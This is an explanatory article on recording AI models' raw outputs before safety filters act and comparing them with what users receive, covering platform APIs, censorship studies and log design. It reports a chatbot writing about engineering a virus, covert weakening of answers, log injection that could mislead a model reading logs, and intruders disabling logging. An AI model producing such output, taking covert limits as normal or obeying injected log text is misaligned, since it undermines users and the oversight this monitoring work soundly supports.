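# Logging AI outputs before moderation and comparing them with what users receive

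## How a model's answer can differ from what the user receives

Many companies that offer a chatbot or an image generator put automated safety checks around the model. Some of these checks examine the model's answer before the user receives it, and can stop it, edit it or replace it with a stock message. The *raw output* is the text, image or other content the model generated, before any check acted on it. The *delivered output* is what the user received. The *gap* is any difference between the two.

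Pre-moderation logging means recording the model's raw output, the filter's decision and the delivered output, so that the deployer (the organisation that runs the product) can compare them later. The deployer can then find out how often the model generates material that breaks the product's rules, which is mostly not visible in the delivered text.

### One request, stage by stage

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that image model, describes the checks that run when a user asks ChatGPT for a picture. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort content into categories, first test the written request, and a request that breaks policy goes no further. A separate monitoring model then examines all the text and images going into the generator. After the generator makes the picture, the monitor examines it before the user can see it. The checks before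 the generator are *input filters*, and the check after it is an *output filter*. Text chatbots follow much the same order, except that the output filter often runs while the model is still writing.

An input filter may check more than the words the user typed. According to Anthropic's help page for Claude users, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks also cover files, stored memory and web search results, so an attached document can trigger one. When an input filter stops a request, the model generates nothing, so there is no raw output to compare with what the user received. The log can contain only the request, the filter's decision and whatever message the user got.

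Products that search the web can also stop after receiving the search results but before sending any of the answer. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) found that three of the five Chinese chatbots they studied (DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat) sometimes did this.

If the request gets through, the model may respond with a *refusal*, its own text declining to help. There is no reason for the output filter to block it, so the user receives the raw output word for word. When the filter blocks an answer, the user instead receives a different message or nothing at all. Refusals and blocks can look the same on the screen. Ablove and colleagues had to inspect DeepSeek's network traffic to distinguish its input blocks, its output blocks and the model's own refusals.

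A deployer that uses another company's model through an application programming interface (API) has to tell these events apart by the codes it returns. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* and *Refusals and fallback* document the codes for Claude, and Google Cloud documents those for its image generation.

| Event | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops the request before any output | Stop reason "refusal", empty content | Blocked reason attached to the prompt | None |
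| Model refuses | Ordinary text | Usually ordinary text, finish reason "STOP" | None |
| Filter stops the answer | Stop reason "refusal", sometimes after partial text | Finish reason "IMAGE_SAFETY" or similar | Yes |

Anthropic's "refusal" code marks a stop by the filter, so a deployer who counts those codes as the model's own refusals will attribute them to the wrong source. The company's guidance has been inconsistent on this point. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in June, in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, that both filter stops and the model's own refusals carry the code, but in the streaming documentation, whose examples use a later model, the model's refusals arrive as plain text. The safest course is to send a prompt that the model reliably declines and look at what comes back. A filter's stop also arrives with the ordinary HTTP success code, so monitoring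 that watches only for errors will miss it.

Delivery can also change what the user receives. When a filter stops requests in the Claude apps, the system by default reruns many of them on a less capable model, with a notice and a label naming the model that answered. API customers have to switch this on. The user then receives the raw output of a different model, so a useful record has to identify both models. For about an hour afterwards, the API may also send later turns of that conversation directly to the second model. The first model generates nothing on those turns, so a drop in its blocked outputs may reflect only this routing. Platforms also differ in how much of the stopped text they provide.

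Users sometimes can't see all the text that a server sends. In tests by Ablove and colleagues, Baidu-Chat sometimes sent a complete answer to the browser, which then displayed only a word or two of it.

### Suppression that leaves no gap

A deployer or developer can also weaken an answer before or during generation, which a comparison of raw and delivered outputs would not detect. Anthropic briefly did this with Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the system gave deliberately weaker help on requests about developing advanced AI and did not tell the user. The model's system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), listed rewriting the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs) and light retraining as possible methods. Anthropic said that about 0.03%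 of traffic was affected, and after protests it agreed to make the safeguard visible. All of the listed methods change the raw output itself, so it would have matched what the user received.

Training can have the same effect. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship inside DeepSeek's models, tested DeepSeek-V3 on 10,030 politically sensitive prompts. It reports that 12.9% of them drew a template-like reply favourable to China that did not answer the question, and 0.5% drew an outright refusal. The researchers had picked the prompts because a sister model, R1, tended to censor them, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more of the prompt's key terms than the answer did. A log would have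 to keep both the reasoning and the answer to show this difference.

### Four outcomes

Any raw output that reaches an output filter can be classified by whether it was harmful and whether the filter stopped it. A *harmful output* here means one that breaks the deployer's written content policy, whatever an outsider may think of the policy.

| | Filter blocks it | User receives it |
|---|---|---|
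| **Harmful raw output** | Correct block | Leak |
| **Harmless raw output** | False block | Correct delivery |

An edited answer can go in either column, depending on whether the edit removed the harmful part. The table leaves out requests that an input filter blocked, because the model produced no output to judge.

Published results rarely count safe and unsafe outputs separately among both blocked and delivered responses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports tests of the company's image system using prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. With the main model, 77.0% of prompts led to a safe picture, the safety system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a leak, meaning an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. OpenAI labels the blocked group "unsafe generation blocked" but defines it as every prompt that the system blocked. That group would also include any harmless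 pictures that the filter stopped by mistake, so the results don't show how many blocks were false.

Developers sometimes accept false blocks deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many were innocent, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In Anthropic's tests, an August 2026 update cut diversions of biology requests to a weaker model by about 85%. Some of those diversions happened before the model had written anything, so not all were false blocks in the strict sense, but the effect on the user was much the same.

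### Answers that users saw disappear

Users normally can't see the difference between the model's answer and what they receive. It becomes visible when a product displays an answer as the model writes it and the filter flags the text shortly after it has appeared.

An early report came from the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, who talked to the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine for two hours in February 2023. When Roose pressed it about its darkest wishes, the chatbot wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. Roose (2023) reports in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that a safety filter then appeared to delete the message and replace it with a generic error. He could only infer the filter from what happened on the screen.

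Two years later, the DeepSeek app let many more people see answers before they were removed. Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, asked it in English about the camps in Xinjiang and got a 677-word answer that mentioned mass detention and torture. Two seconds later, the line "Let's talk about something else" replaced the answer. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, saw the same thing with questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, but found that a small version of the model running on a laptop did answer them. The laptop result is weak evidence of a filter in the online service, because the small version was another company's model retrained on the output of DeepSeek's model.

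Much firmer evidence came from Ablove and colleagues, who intercepted and decrypted the traffic between the chatbots and a browser in March 2025. They asked each of the five services 80 sensitive questions, in English and in two forms of written Chinese, and repeated everything five times. When asked who leads China, Alibaba's Qwen sent a two-sentence answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a content security warning. DeepSeek's answers normally ended with the code "stop", but the ones that disappeared ended with "content_filter". The interrupted answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so almost all the text had already reached the user's machine.

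Their results also show that when a deployer tests its own system, one trial of a prompt is poor evidence that the answer will reach users. Four of the five services blocked the same questions at the input stage in all five runs, but output blocks were much less consistent. Of the 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, only 29 recurred in every run. An output filter acts on the model's answer, which varies from run to run.

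The program that Ablove and colleagues used to save the text on the page missed these short-lived answers, so they had to recover them from the network traffic. A deployer that stores only the final version of each conversation will also miss them. It will record the stock line as the delivered output, even though the user received the answer for two seconds, long enough to take a screenshot. The record should include what appeared and when the system withdrew it.

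### Why keep the raw output

The OpenAI card for Images 2.0 gives the best published reason to store unacceptable answers even when users see only acceptable ones. It covers two modes, an instant mode that generates a picture directly and a thinking mode that reasons about the request first. OpenAI ran prompts designed to elicit forbidden images through both, and an automated grader judged the raw pictures.

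In instant mode, 22.0% of the raw images broke policy (685 of 3,112), compared with 6.7% in thinking mode (464 of 6,944). Once OpenAI counted what its filters would have caught, the share of safe outcomes was 99.1% in one mode and 99.2% in the other. Filtering almost erased a more than threefold difference, which shows that delivered outputs can reveal very little about the model behind them. The prompts were hostile, and the comparison is between two modes offered at the same time, so it does not show any model getting worse.

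The leaks were nearly equal partly by luck, because the filters caught 96.1% of the bad pictures from instant mode but only 87.5% of those from thinking mode. If a filter caught a fixed share of failures, leaks would rise in proportion to them, and a deployer could in principle detect the change in the delivered text, but the harmful cases there would be rare. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and the filter stops 95% of the harmful ones. Users then receive 50 harmful answers. If the model deteriorates and produces 3,000 harmful answers, users receive 150. A reviewer who reads 1,000 delivered answers at random will most likely find no harmful ones on either day, while the number of harmful answers blocked rises from 950 to 2,850.

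Deployers need to keep the text of blocked answers so that someone can review it. Storing only a count of blocks would be cheaper and better for users' privacy, but nobody could tell from the count which blocks were correct. If the count jumped, the cause could as easily be a retuned filter or a new group of users as a change in the model.

A change in the model's output that the filter hides still matters because it can reach users later. Deployers loosen filters when customers complain, as Anthropic did with biology, and a new feature may send output to users without passing it through the filter.

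### How far the comparison with near misses holds

Studying correct blocks resembles aviation's long-standing practice of studying near misses, which are events, such as two aircraft passing too close, that could have ended in an accident but did not. Airliner accidents are too rare for safety bodies to learn much about everyday risk from them alone. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and others since 1976. Correct blocks are likewise far more numerous than leaks, come from the same model, and do not harm users.

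Blocked answers differ from aviation near misses in several ways. A near miss often ends well because of luck or someone's quick reaction, whereas a block is a routine safeguard, more like an automatic collision warning. Pilots don't try to crash, but some users work hard to get forbidden answers, and one persistent person can trigger thousands of blocks in an afternoon. A pilot who files a report has judged the event dangerous, while a block shows only that a classifier flagged the answer, and many blocked answers would have harmed nobody.

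The most serious difference from aviation is that a leak can go unnoticed. Investigators know when an airliner has crashed and can check whether near misses had given warning of it, but an answer that the filter wrongly let through looks like any other delivered answer. Fewer blocks can therefore mean that the model has improved or that the filter is missing more. A deployer can tell which only by also checking a sample of the answers that the filter let through.

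## Recording the answer before the filter acts

A deployer that runs both the model and the output filter can save every raw output, because the text passes through its own code before reaching the filter. Many deployers instead rent a model from a cloud company that runs its own filter before returning the answer. They can save only what the company returns, which varies by service.

A deployer that adds its own filter can easily overlook the one the model provider already applies. Some firms send their calls through a gateway, a program that sits between their applications and the provider, and keep their logs there. The gateway receives answers only after the provider's filter has acted on them, so if the provider emptied a blocked answer, the gateway will record an empty answer as the model's output.

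### What each platform returns

Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS rents out models from several developers, gives some of the fullest access. A caller can request a trace, which reports what the filter (AWS calls it a guardrail) decided. AWS's *Test your guardrail* explains that the trace holds the blocked text in a field named `modelOutput` and lists each filter the text violated, with the filter's confidence, strength setting and action. For a streamed answer, the trace comes only with the last piece, so the caller loses it if the connection breaks early. The ordinary trace lists only violations, so it has no scores for answers that passed. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026) lists another setting, `enabled_full`, which may be worth trying if a deployer needs those scores.

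Bedrock can also write each call to storage in the deployer's own account, but these invocation logs are off by default. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, they cover only calls to the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint (an endpoint is an address that receives calls). Calls to another endpoint, `bedrock-mantle`, are not logged. A deployer can detect missing entries by comparing the number of log entries with the number of requests its application sent. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content appears in these logs as plain text, which helps reviewers but is a privacy risk.

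When Google's filter blocks an answer from Gemini, the content field comes back empty, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, so the deployer can't read what the model wrote. The deployer can still count blocks and chart scores, because it gets the reason for the stop and, for each of four harm categories, one score for the probability of harm and another for its severity.

To get the text, the deployer has to turn off Google's blocking and do the blocking itself. `OFF` and `BLOCK_NONE` both turn off Google's blocking, but only `BLOCK_NONE` still returns the scores, and Google does not offer it to every customer. The same page gives `OFF` as the default for recent models in one place and a medium threshold as the default in another, so it is safer to choose a setting explicitly. Deployers cannot configure Google's filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal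 information.

On Azure, a filtered answer usually comes back with no content unless the customer streams it, though Microsoft notes that long answers occasionally return in part. An annotate-only setting returns the filter's ratings without blocking anything, but customers need Microsoft's approval to use it. Without approval, a customer can set the filter to block only high-severity content. The customer can then read the low- and medium-severity answers, but not the high-severity ones, which it most needs to study.

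For text, OpenAI can let the developer decide whether to show an answer. A developer can request moderation scores along with the answer, and according to OpenAI the model then generates as normal. The developer receives the raw output, with a flag and scores for both the request and the answer, and should check these results before showing anything to a user. A refusal that mentions a dangerous subject can also trigger a flag, so a flag doesn't prove that an answer was harmful.

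OpenAI's image service gives developers far less information. In *API Issue*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user who had requested six pictures posted the resulting error. It gave the stage of the block ("output") and the category ("sexual"), but no picture. The user added that the service sometimes returns fewer pictures than requested without any error. A log should therefore record both the number of pictures requested and the number received.

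Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, scores generated text for toxicity by default and saves the results in an audit store in the customer's Data 360 database (Salesforce, *Toxicity Scoring with Models API*). *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* (Bhonsle, 2024) describes one table that holds the text the model generated and another that holds the new version if the application changed that text before showing it, for example by translating it. This is close to a paired record, although the system scores answers and leaves any blocking to the application.

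With Claude, a deployer's access to the original output depends on whether the answer is streamed. If Anthropic's filter stops a streamed answer partway, the deployer keeps the text that has already arrived. If the answer is not streamed and the request passes to a second model, Anthropic omits the first model's text and reports only how many tokens (short pieces of text) it produced. Anthropic may hold more than its customers can see. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, users of Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days.

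| Service | Text that fails the output check | By default or on request | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Returned in the trace or logs | On request | The calling application and anyone with access to the logs |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Withheld, scores returned | Text only if the deployer turns blocking off | The calling application |
| Azure OpenAI | Usually withheld | Text with annotate-only, after approval | The calling application |
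| OpenAI text, with moderation scores | Returned in full | Text by default, scores on request | The calling application |
| OpenAI images | Withheld, stage and category returned | Neither | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Claude API | The part already streamed | By default when streaming | The calling application |
| Salesforce | Stored with its scores | By default | Staff with access to Data 360 |

### Running a filter without letting it block

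Several platforms can run a filter on live traffic without letting it change anything. AWS calls this *detect mode*, and its *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes it as an alternative to blocking a text or masking parts of it. The guardrail checks the text as usual and records its findings in the trace, but the text goes on unchanged. The deployer can choose different actions for requests and answers.

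In an AWS example, a violence filter has its strength set to HIGH and its action set to NONE. The trace shows `detected: true`, with LOW confidence. At HIGH strength, the filter blocks even low-confidence detections, so it would have stopped this text in blocking mode. The deployer can use these results to tune the filter before letting it block.

Microsoft's annotate mode works in much the same way. According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, each answer comes with a severity rating for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a `filtered` field that shows whether the filter acted. Some optional checks, such as the one for known copyrighted text, have a separate `detected` field. If `detected` is true and `filtered` is false, the check detected something but the filter did not act on it.

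In detect mode, users receive harmful answers too, unless the deployer blocks them in its own code using the scores the filter returns. The deployer then has every raw output and can choose its own threshold, but a bug in that code could let everything through. The record also has to show which mode was on, because in detect mode the filter removes nothing and the gap is zero, whatever the model writes.

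### The paired record, field by field

A *paired record* joins the raw output, the filter's decision and the delivered output for one response. For example, a cookery site's chatbot might explain how to joint a chicken, and a violence filter might block the explanation.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request ID | An identifier shared by every entry about this request | rq-20418 |
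| Attempt | Which try this was | 1 |
| User's request | The text, or a link to it | "How do I take the legs off a chicken?" |
| Model | The model requested and the one that answered | cook-3.1, cook-3.1 |
| System prompt version | The deployer's standing instructions to the model | sp-14 |
| Filter version and mode | The exact configuration in force | out-2.2, blocking |
| Raw output | What the model wrote | "Cut the skin between the leg and the body, then bend the leg back until the joint pops out." |
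| Complete? | Whether the model reached the end | Yes |
| Filter status | Whether the check ran properly | Completed |
| Scores | Every category, not only the highest | Violence 0.71, all others under 0.05 |
| Threshold | The value in force at that moment | 0.60 |
| Action | Delivered, edited, blocked or withdrawn | Blocked |
| Delivered output | What the user received | "Sorry, I can't help with that." |
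| Times | Generation, decision, delivery and any withdrawal | 14:02:07, 14:02:08, 14:02:08, none |

A reviewer can see from this record that the filter blocked the answer by mistake. The raw output alone might have been enough here, but many answers make sense only when read with the request.

The version fields need care because platforms version their filters differently. On Bedrock, a numbered guardrail version is a fixed snapshot, but the DRAFT version changes whenever someone edits it, so a record that lists only DRAFT doesn't identify the settings. Google does not version its configurable filters separately from its models, so the record has to use the model version for both. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. A deployer that calls the model as `omni-moderation-latest` should at least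 record the date of each call.

A platform's own log won't contain everything either. Bedrock's invocation log records the time, the request ID, the model, the caller's identity, and the text of the request and response. The documented format has no separate field for the system prompt's version, but the caller can add it as a tag in `requestMetadata`, the only field that AWS leaves to the caller. Bedrock stores images and any text over 100 kilobytes in separate files and puts only a link in the log entry, so anyone who copies or deletes log entries has to copy or delete those files too.

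The record has to include the rule for blocking as well as the threshold, or nobody will be able to work out later why the filter acted. By default, Google's API uses both the probability and the severity score to decide whether to block an answer, but a threshold set through its web console uses only the probability. The two scores can differ, as in Google's example of a blocked answer, where the category "dangerous content" has a high probability (0.95) and a medium severity (0.43).

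Any written reasoning needs its own field, with a note of whether a filter examined it. Bedrock's content filters, for example, skip it.

### Placing the logger

If a deployer logs the answer after the filter has acted, the log contains the substitute message instead of the raw output. A blocked answer then looks like a polite reply from the model, and comparing the log with what the user received shows no difference. Web applications commonly log the responses they send, so a deployer that relies on its existing logs may well have this problem.

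In its own system, a deployer should save the raw output as soon as the model finishes, before calling the filter. It can then add the filter's decision and, just before sending the response to the user, the final text, using the request ID to link the three parts. If the program instead writes the whole record at the end, a crash in the filter will lose the output that caused it.

A deployer can use a nonsense phrase to test whether the logger is in the right place. Bedrock lets deployers block exact words or phrases, so the deployer can add "purple teapot 7731", set the filter to block it in answers but only detect it in requests, and ask the model to repeat it. The record should show the phrase as the raw output and the stock message as the delivered output. The test is worth repeating after every software release.

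### Answers that stop partway

When a product shows an answer as the model writes it, the filter has to work on incomplete text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the default, the guardrail scans each piece of text before sending it to the user. In asynchronous mode, it sends each piece immediately and scans in the background. Once it finds something harmful, it blocks the pieces that follow, but the user may already have read the harmful part. The guardrail also can't mask personal details in this mode. Azure also offers an asynchronous filter for streamed answers.

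A deployer using asynchronous filtering should save the pieces of output as it sends them, so that the record of delivered output includes whatever the user saw before the filter blocked the response.

The length of the surviving text also depends on how often the filter runs. During streaming, Bedrock's agents apply the guardrail every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). A self-hosted gateway from Cisco holds back roughly the first 1,024 bytes, then scans after at least every 500 additional characters. These scans look only for fixed text patterns, and the gateway does not run its slower check, a language model acting as judge, on each piece. The record should name the check that made the decision because the two checks can disagree about the same answer.

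Some filters aim to stop an answer as early as possible. Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), built a monitor that judges each token as the model produces it and ends the answer once a set number have been judged harmful. A higher number causes fewer false alarms but more misses. They trained and tested the monitor on about 29,000 labelled pairs of prompts and answers. It saw on average only the first 18% of an answer but performed about as well as filters that read the whole text, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) above 0.95.

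Stopping an answer early is good for users, but it leaves reviewers with a fragment. The researchers could check their monitor against complete answers because those answers already existed. In a live product, the model never writes the rest, so nobody can know whether a suspicious opening would have led to instructions or to a warning. The record should at least mark the raw output as incomplete. A deployer that runs its own model could also let a small sample of stopped answers continue out of the user's sight, though this would take some computing time and deliberately produce harmful text.

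### Retries and changes of model

One request can produce several raw outputs. An application may try again after a block, or the user may regenerate the answer. Some services can also return several candidate answers, and on Azure the filter can block one while the others pass. Each candidate or attempt needs its own record under the shared request ID. If the deployer keeps only the last attempt, its figures will omit the earlier blocks.

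Counting every attempt as a separate event causes the opposite error. In their guide to Claude Fable 5, Bricken and colleagues warn that sending a refused conversation to the same model again will trigger the filter again, because the offending text is still in the history. A program stuck in a retry loop could therefore log dozens of blocks for a single refused conversation.

When a request to Fable 5 passes to its fallback model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, the API returns a list called `usage.iterations` that shows each model that ran and how many tokens it produced. A separate marker in the answer shows where one model took over from another. The list is the better source for the record because Anthropic omits the marker on later turns that go directly to the fallback model.

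If the block comes partway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the first model's text. The user then receives a single answer written by two models, so the record has to show where the first one stopped. If the answer isn't streamed, the second model starts afresh, and the deployer can tell only from the token count in the list that the first one wrote anything.

These switches also caused trouble for people testing Fable 5. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, put the notice of a switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators had to search the logs to find which answers came from Opus 4.8. Anyone who didn't check would have attributed those answers to Fable 5.

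Tools also use different names for the same event. Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records a final "refusal" from Claude as "content_filter". A deployer that combines logs from several tools should keep the provider's original code next to its own label.

### Edited answers

A filter can also change part of an answer and deliver the rest. In a Bedrock log published by the security company Prowler, the user received a reply with the label `{CREDIT_DEBIT_CARD_NUMBER}` in place of a card number, while the `modelOutput` field in the same entry still held the number. The record should list each such edit as a separate action, with its position in the text. Otherwise a product that masks thousands of phone numbers a day will seem to have a very large gap, although its model may be writing nothing dangerous.

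Salesforce's system removes personal details from the request before the model sees it, then puts them back into the answer. The model's text and the user's text can therefore differ by a name or an address even when no safety filter has acted. An automatic comparison has to recognise these substitutions and exclude them when measuring the gap.

### Tool calls

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by running a command, searching a database or sending an email. Much of what it writes never reaches the user as text. Its raw output includes the instructions it writes for these tools. The record needs to show whether each instruction reached the tool and whether the tool carried it out, because a harmful command can do damage even if the user never sees it.

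Filters may cover only part of this traffic. OpenAI's moderation scores cover the arguments the model fills in for a tool and the results that come back, when these appear in the conversation, but not the tools' names and descriptions. With streaming, the scores arrive only after the model has finished, so an application that runs each command as soon as it appears will act before it has a score. Cisco's gateway, when set to block, holds tool calls until the stream ends.

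A block can also cut off a tool call partway through. The model writes these calls in a structured format called JSON, and an incomplete call is not valid JSON. Bricken and colleagues tell developers to leave such fragments out when they continue the conversation, but the log should keep them. Storing the call as plain text is safest, because a logger that accepts only valid JSON would drop the interrupted calls. When several agents work together, the log also needs to identify the agent, because a refusal moves only the agent that received it to the second model.

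### When the filter fails to answer

Filters sometimes fail or time out. On Azure, the answer then goes to the user unfiltered with an ordinary success code, and the only sign is an error message in the filter results. OpenAI returns an error in place of the scores. The record includes a filter status field because a logging program may enter a missing score as zero, which would make an unchecked answer look safe.

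Sometimes no check was due to run. By default, Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, a plug-in that connects the company's gateway to Amazon's filter, examines only requests. On its Compute Blog, AWS describes a program that searches the logs of successful Bedrock calls for evidence of a guardrail and lists the calls without one. Even a zero that a moderation model returned may mean that the content wasn't checked for that category. OpenAI's moderation model covers categories such as harassment in text only, and it returns 0 in those categories for a picture without text. The field `category_applied_input_types` shows which kinds of input each score covers, so it belongs in the record as well.

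A language model used as a filter can fail in a less obvious way, by running out of tokens before it replies. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked three reasoning models to rate 100 prompts, half of them harmful, for risk on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 16 tokens per reply, o3, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-pro returned no valid scores. They had spent all 16 tokens on hidden reasoning, so their replies were blank. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores and separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones almost perfectly. Leong tested prompts, not answers, but an output filter built on these models could run out of tokens in the same way.

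The effect of a blank reply depends on the program that reads it. Leong's program turned blanks into 1.0, the most dangerous score. In an early test, 12 of 31 models therefore seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous, even the harmless ones. The main cause was the token limit, though Leong at first suspected the models' training. At the 16-token limit, a program that treated blanks as safe would have let every harmful prompt through.

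Deleting the records without scores would not solve the problem, because harmful texts may be more likely to lack one. o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to return a score for half of the simple harmless prompts, and about 117 for half of the harmful ones. At a limit of 80, it scored only 13% of the harmful prompts, whereas Leong's fitted curve for the harmless ones passes 90% at 59 tokens. The harmful prompts also contained strings of characters designed to fool a filter, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the harmful content, the length or those strings made the difference. Whatever the cause, a deployer that deleted the records without scores would have lost mostly harmful cases.

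A higher token limit does not always help. In a later check that allowed at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts. Leong's files also contained two scores, 5.0 and 1945.0, that fell outside the scale from 0 to 1 because the replies were misread. A logging program should reject numbers outside the scale and keep the filter's reply exactly as it arrived.

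Keeping the original reply also lets analysts change how they count a case later. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested language models as judges of posts on the social network Bluesky. When the provider's own filter stopped a post before the model could judge it, the researchers counted the case as "yes", meaning that the post was harmful. They excluded replies longer than 10,000 tokens. Both choices are reasonable for that study, but someone measuring how often the filter makes mistakes would have to treat the blocked posts differently, which is possible only if the log records them as "stopped by provider" rather than "yes".

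### What outsiders can infer without the logs

Researchers and journalists rarely have access to a company's records, but they can learn something from how the product behaves. Ablove and colleagues came close to a paired record by recovering withdrawn answers from the chatbots' network traffic. They opened a new chat for each question so that earlier messages could not affect the result. Their method cannot recover blocked text if a service checks each answer in full before sending it, because the blocked text never enters the traffic.

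Another approach is to ask for an output that the researcher already knows. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that gives a model a text on a social issue and asks it to repeat the text. If the reply differs, something has intervened. The researchers used it on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and ran the same texts through OpenAI's moderation service for comparison. Repeating the test over months can show roughly when a company changed its treatment of a subject, but not, on its own, whether the company changed the model or a filter.

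Outsiders can also compare the replies a company's models give through its website and through its API. Lipphardt et al. (2026) sent prompts to major commercial models both ways and had human annotators, two language models and a separate classifier judge the replies. The websites were consistently more restrictive. Some users in the *API Issue* thread report the reverse for images, saying that ChatGPT produced pictures the API had blocked. Neither comparison isolates the filter's effect, because a website may also give the model different instructions or rewrite the user's request before it reaches the model.

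## Privacy, security and legal duties in keeping the logs

A store of raw outputs contains the most harmful and most personal text that a product generates, including text that a filter removed to protect someone. Amazon Bedrock's invocation logs, for example, can include in plain text the account numbers and home addresses that the sensitive-information filter is meant to catch. Encrypting the storage protects against a stolen disk, but anyone with permission to open the log can still read it. AWS says customers who object can turn the logs off, but then they lose this record of what the model wrote.

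The logs also put people other than users at risk. A model can invent a criminal record for a real person, and if the filter blocks the answer, the log may hold the only copy of the accusation.

### Advice against logging, and the replies

*LLM logging*, the software company GitLab's guide for its own programmers, forbids them to log users' inputs or complete prompts without explicit permission, and ends with a reminder not to log the model's output either. The exception on GitLab.com is a switch named `expanded_ai_logging`, which lets the program record sensitive fields for a particular user. Customers who run GitLab on their own servers have a similar setting. With the switch off, the program still logs an entry, but only with the required fields.

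That works for debugging, where a programmer can often turn on the switch and reproduce the fault. Someone studying blocked answers can't rely on this, because running the prompt again may produce a different answer. A deployer can still borrow GitLab's design by recording basic facts about every response and storing the text only under an approved rule.

*Filter Outputs*, an advice page from the AI security company Mindgard, recommends filtering a model's output before logging it to avoid log injection, in which an attacker plants text that deceives or damages the system that stores it. For example, if a program writes its log as plain text with one line per event, a user could get the model to write an answer that contains a line break followed by "14:02:09 rq-20419 filter=passed". The log would then seem to contain a second response, approved by the filter. Web code in an answer could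 also run in a reviewer's browser, and instructions in an answer could mislead a language model that reads the logs for the deployer.

The deployer can protect the logs without filtering outputs first, which would destroy the text it wants to study. If the program stores each raw output as one field in a structured format such as JSON, any line break in it becomes the two ordinary characters `\n` and can't start a new entry. The review tool should display the field as plain text, never as a web page. Neither measure stops a model from following instructions written in ordinary English, so any model that reads the records should have no tools it could misuse. The deployer can also record only the request ID, not the raw output, in the general application log, which many other programs read.

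### Keeping less text for less time

A separate store for raw outputs limits the privacy risk too, because the deployer can give it stricter access rules and a shorter life. A chatbot's records might be divided like this:

| Store | Contents | Who can read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Request ID, versions, scores, action and times, but no text | Engineers and analysts | 12 months |
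| Text store | Request, raw output and delivered output for a sample of responses | Named reviewers | 30 days |
| Held cases | Records under investigation or legal order | Investigators and lawyers | Until the case closes |

The periods are only examples. The event log covers every response, so the deployer can chart blocks and scores over a year. Reviewers can use the sample to check whether the scores were right, if it includes delivered answers as well as blocked ones. The main drawback is that nobody can run a new filter on older answers, because only the old filter's scores remain.

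Moderation scores can be sensitive even without the text. A high self-harm score attached to an account may reveal something about its owner's health. The event log should therefore identify users by a random code, and the list that links codes to accounts should be stored separately.

Masking names and numbers before storage also reduces the risk, but it can remove evidence a reviewer needs. If an output contains a home address, a reviewer who sees only the label "ADDRESS" can't tell whether it was real, invented or the user's own. The deployer could store the masked version for general review and let a few people open the original, with a record of who did so and why.

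Deletion has to cover every copy, including backups, search indexes and spreadsheets reviewers have exported. One method is to encrypt each day's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. This makes every copy that is still encrypted unreadable, but exported spreadsheets stay readable, so it is better to prevent exports.

### Stopping someone from switching off the log

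An intruder in a deployer's cloud account has reason to disable the log, and on Bedrock this takes a single command. Elastic, which sells search and security software, offers a ready-made detection rule, *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, that looks for two commands. `DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` stops the logging. `PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` changes its settings, and an intruder can use it to send the logs to storage that the deployer doesn't monitor. Redirection may be worse, because the intruder can then read users' conversations while logging still appears to be on.

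Every five minutes, the rule searches CloudTrail, AWS's record of administrative actions, for successful uses of either command and raises a high-severity alert if it finds one. Planned migrations trigger it too, so whoever receives the alert should find out who ran the command and whether the change was approved. If the settings have changed, they should check that the organisation owns the new destination. Elastic also recommends checking for tampering with CloudTrail itself and looking at what else the same identity did, since it may have then used the models without leaving a record.

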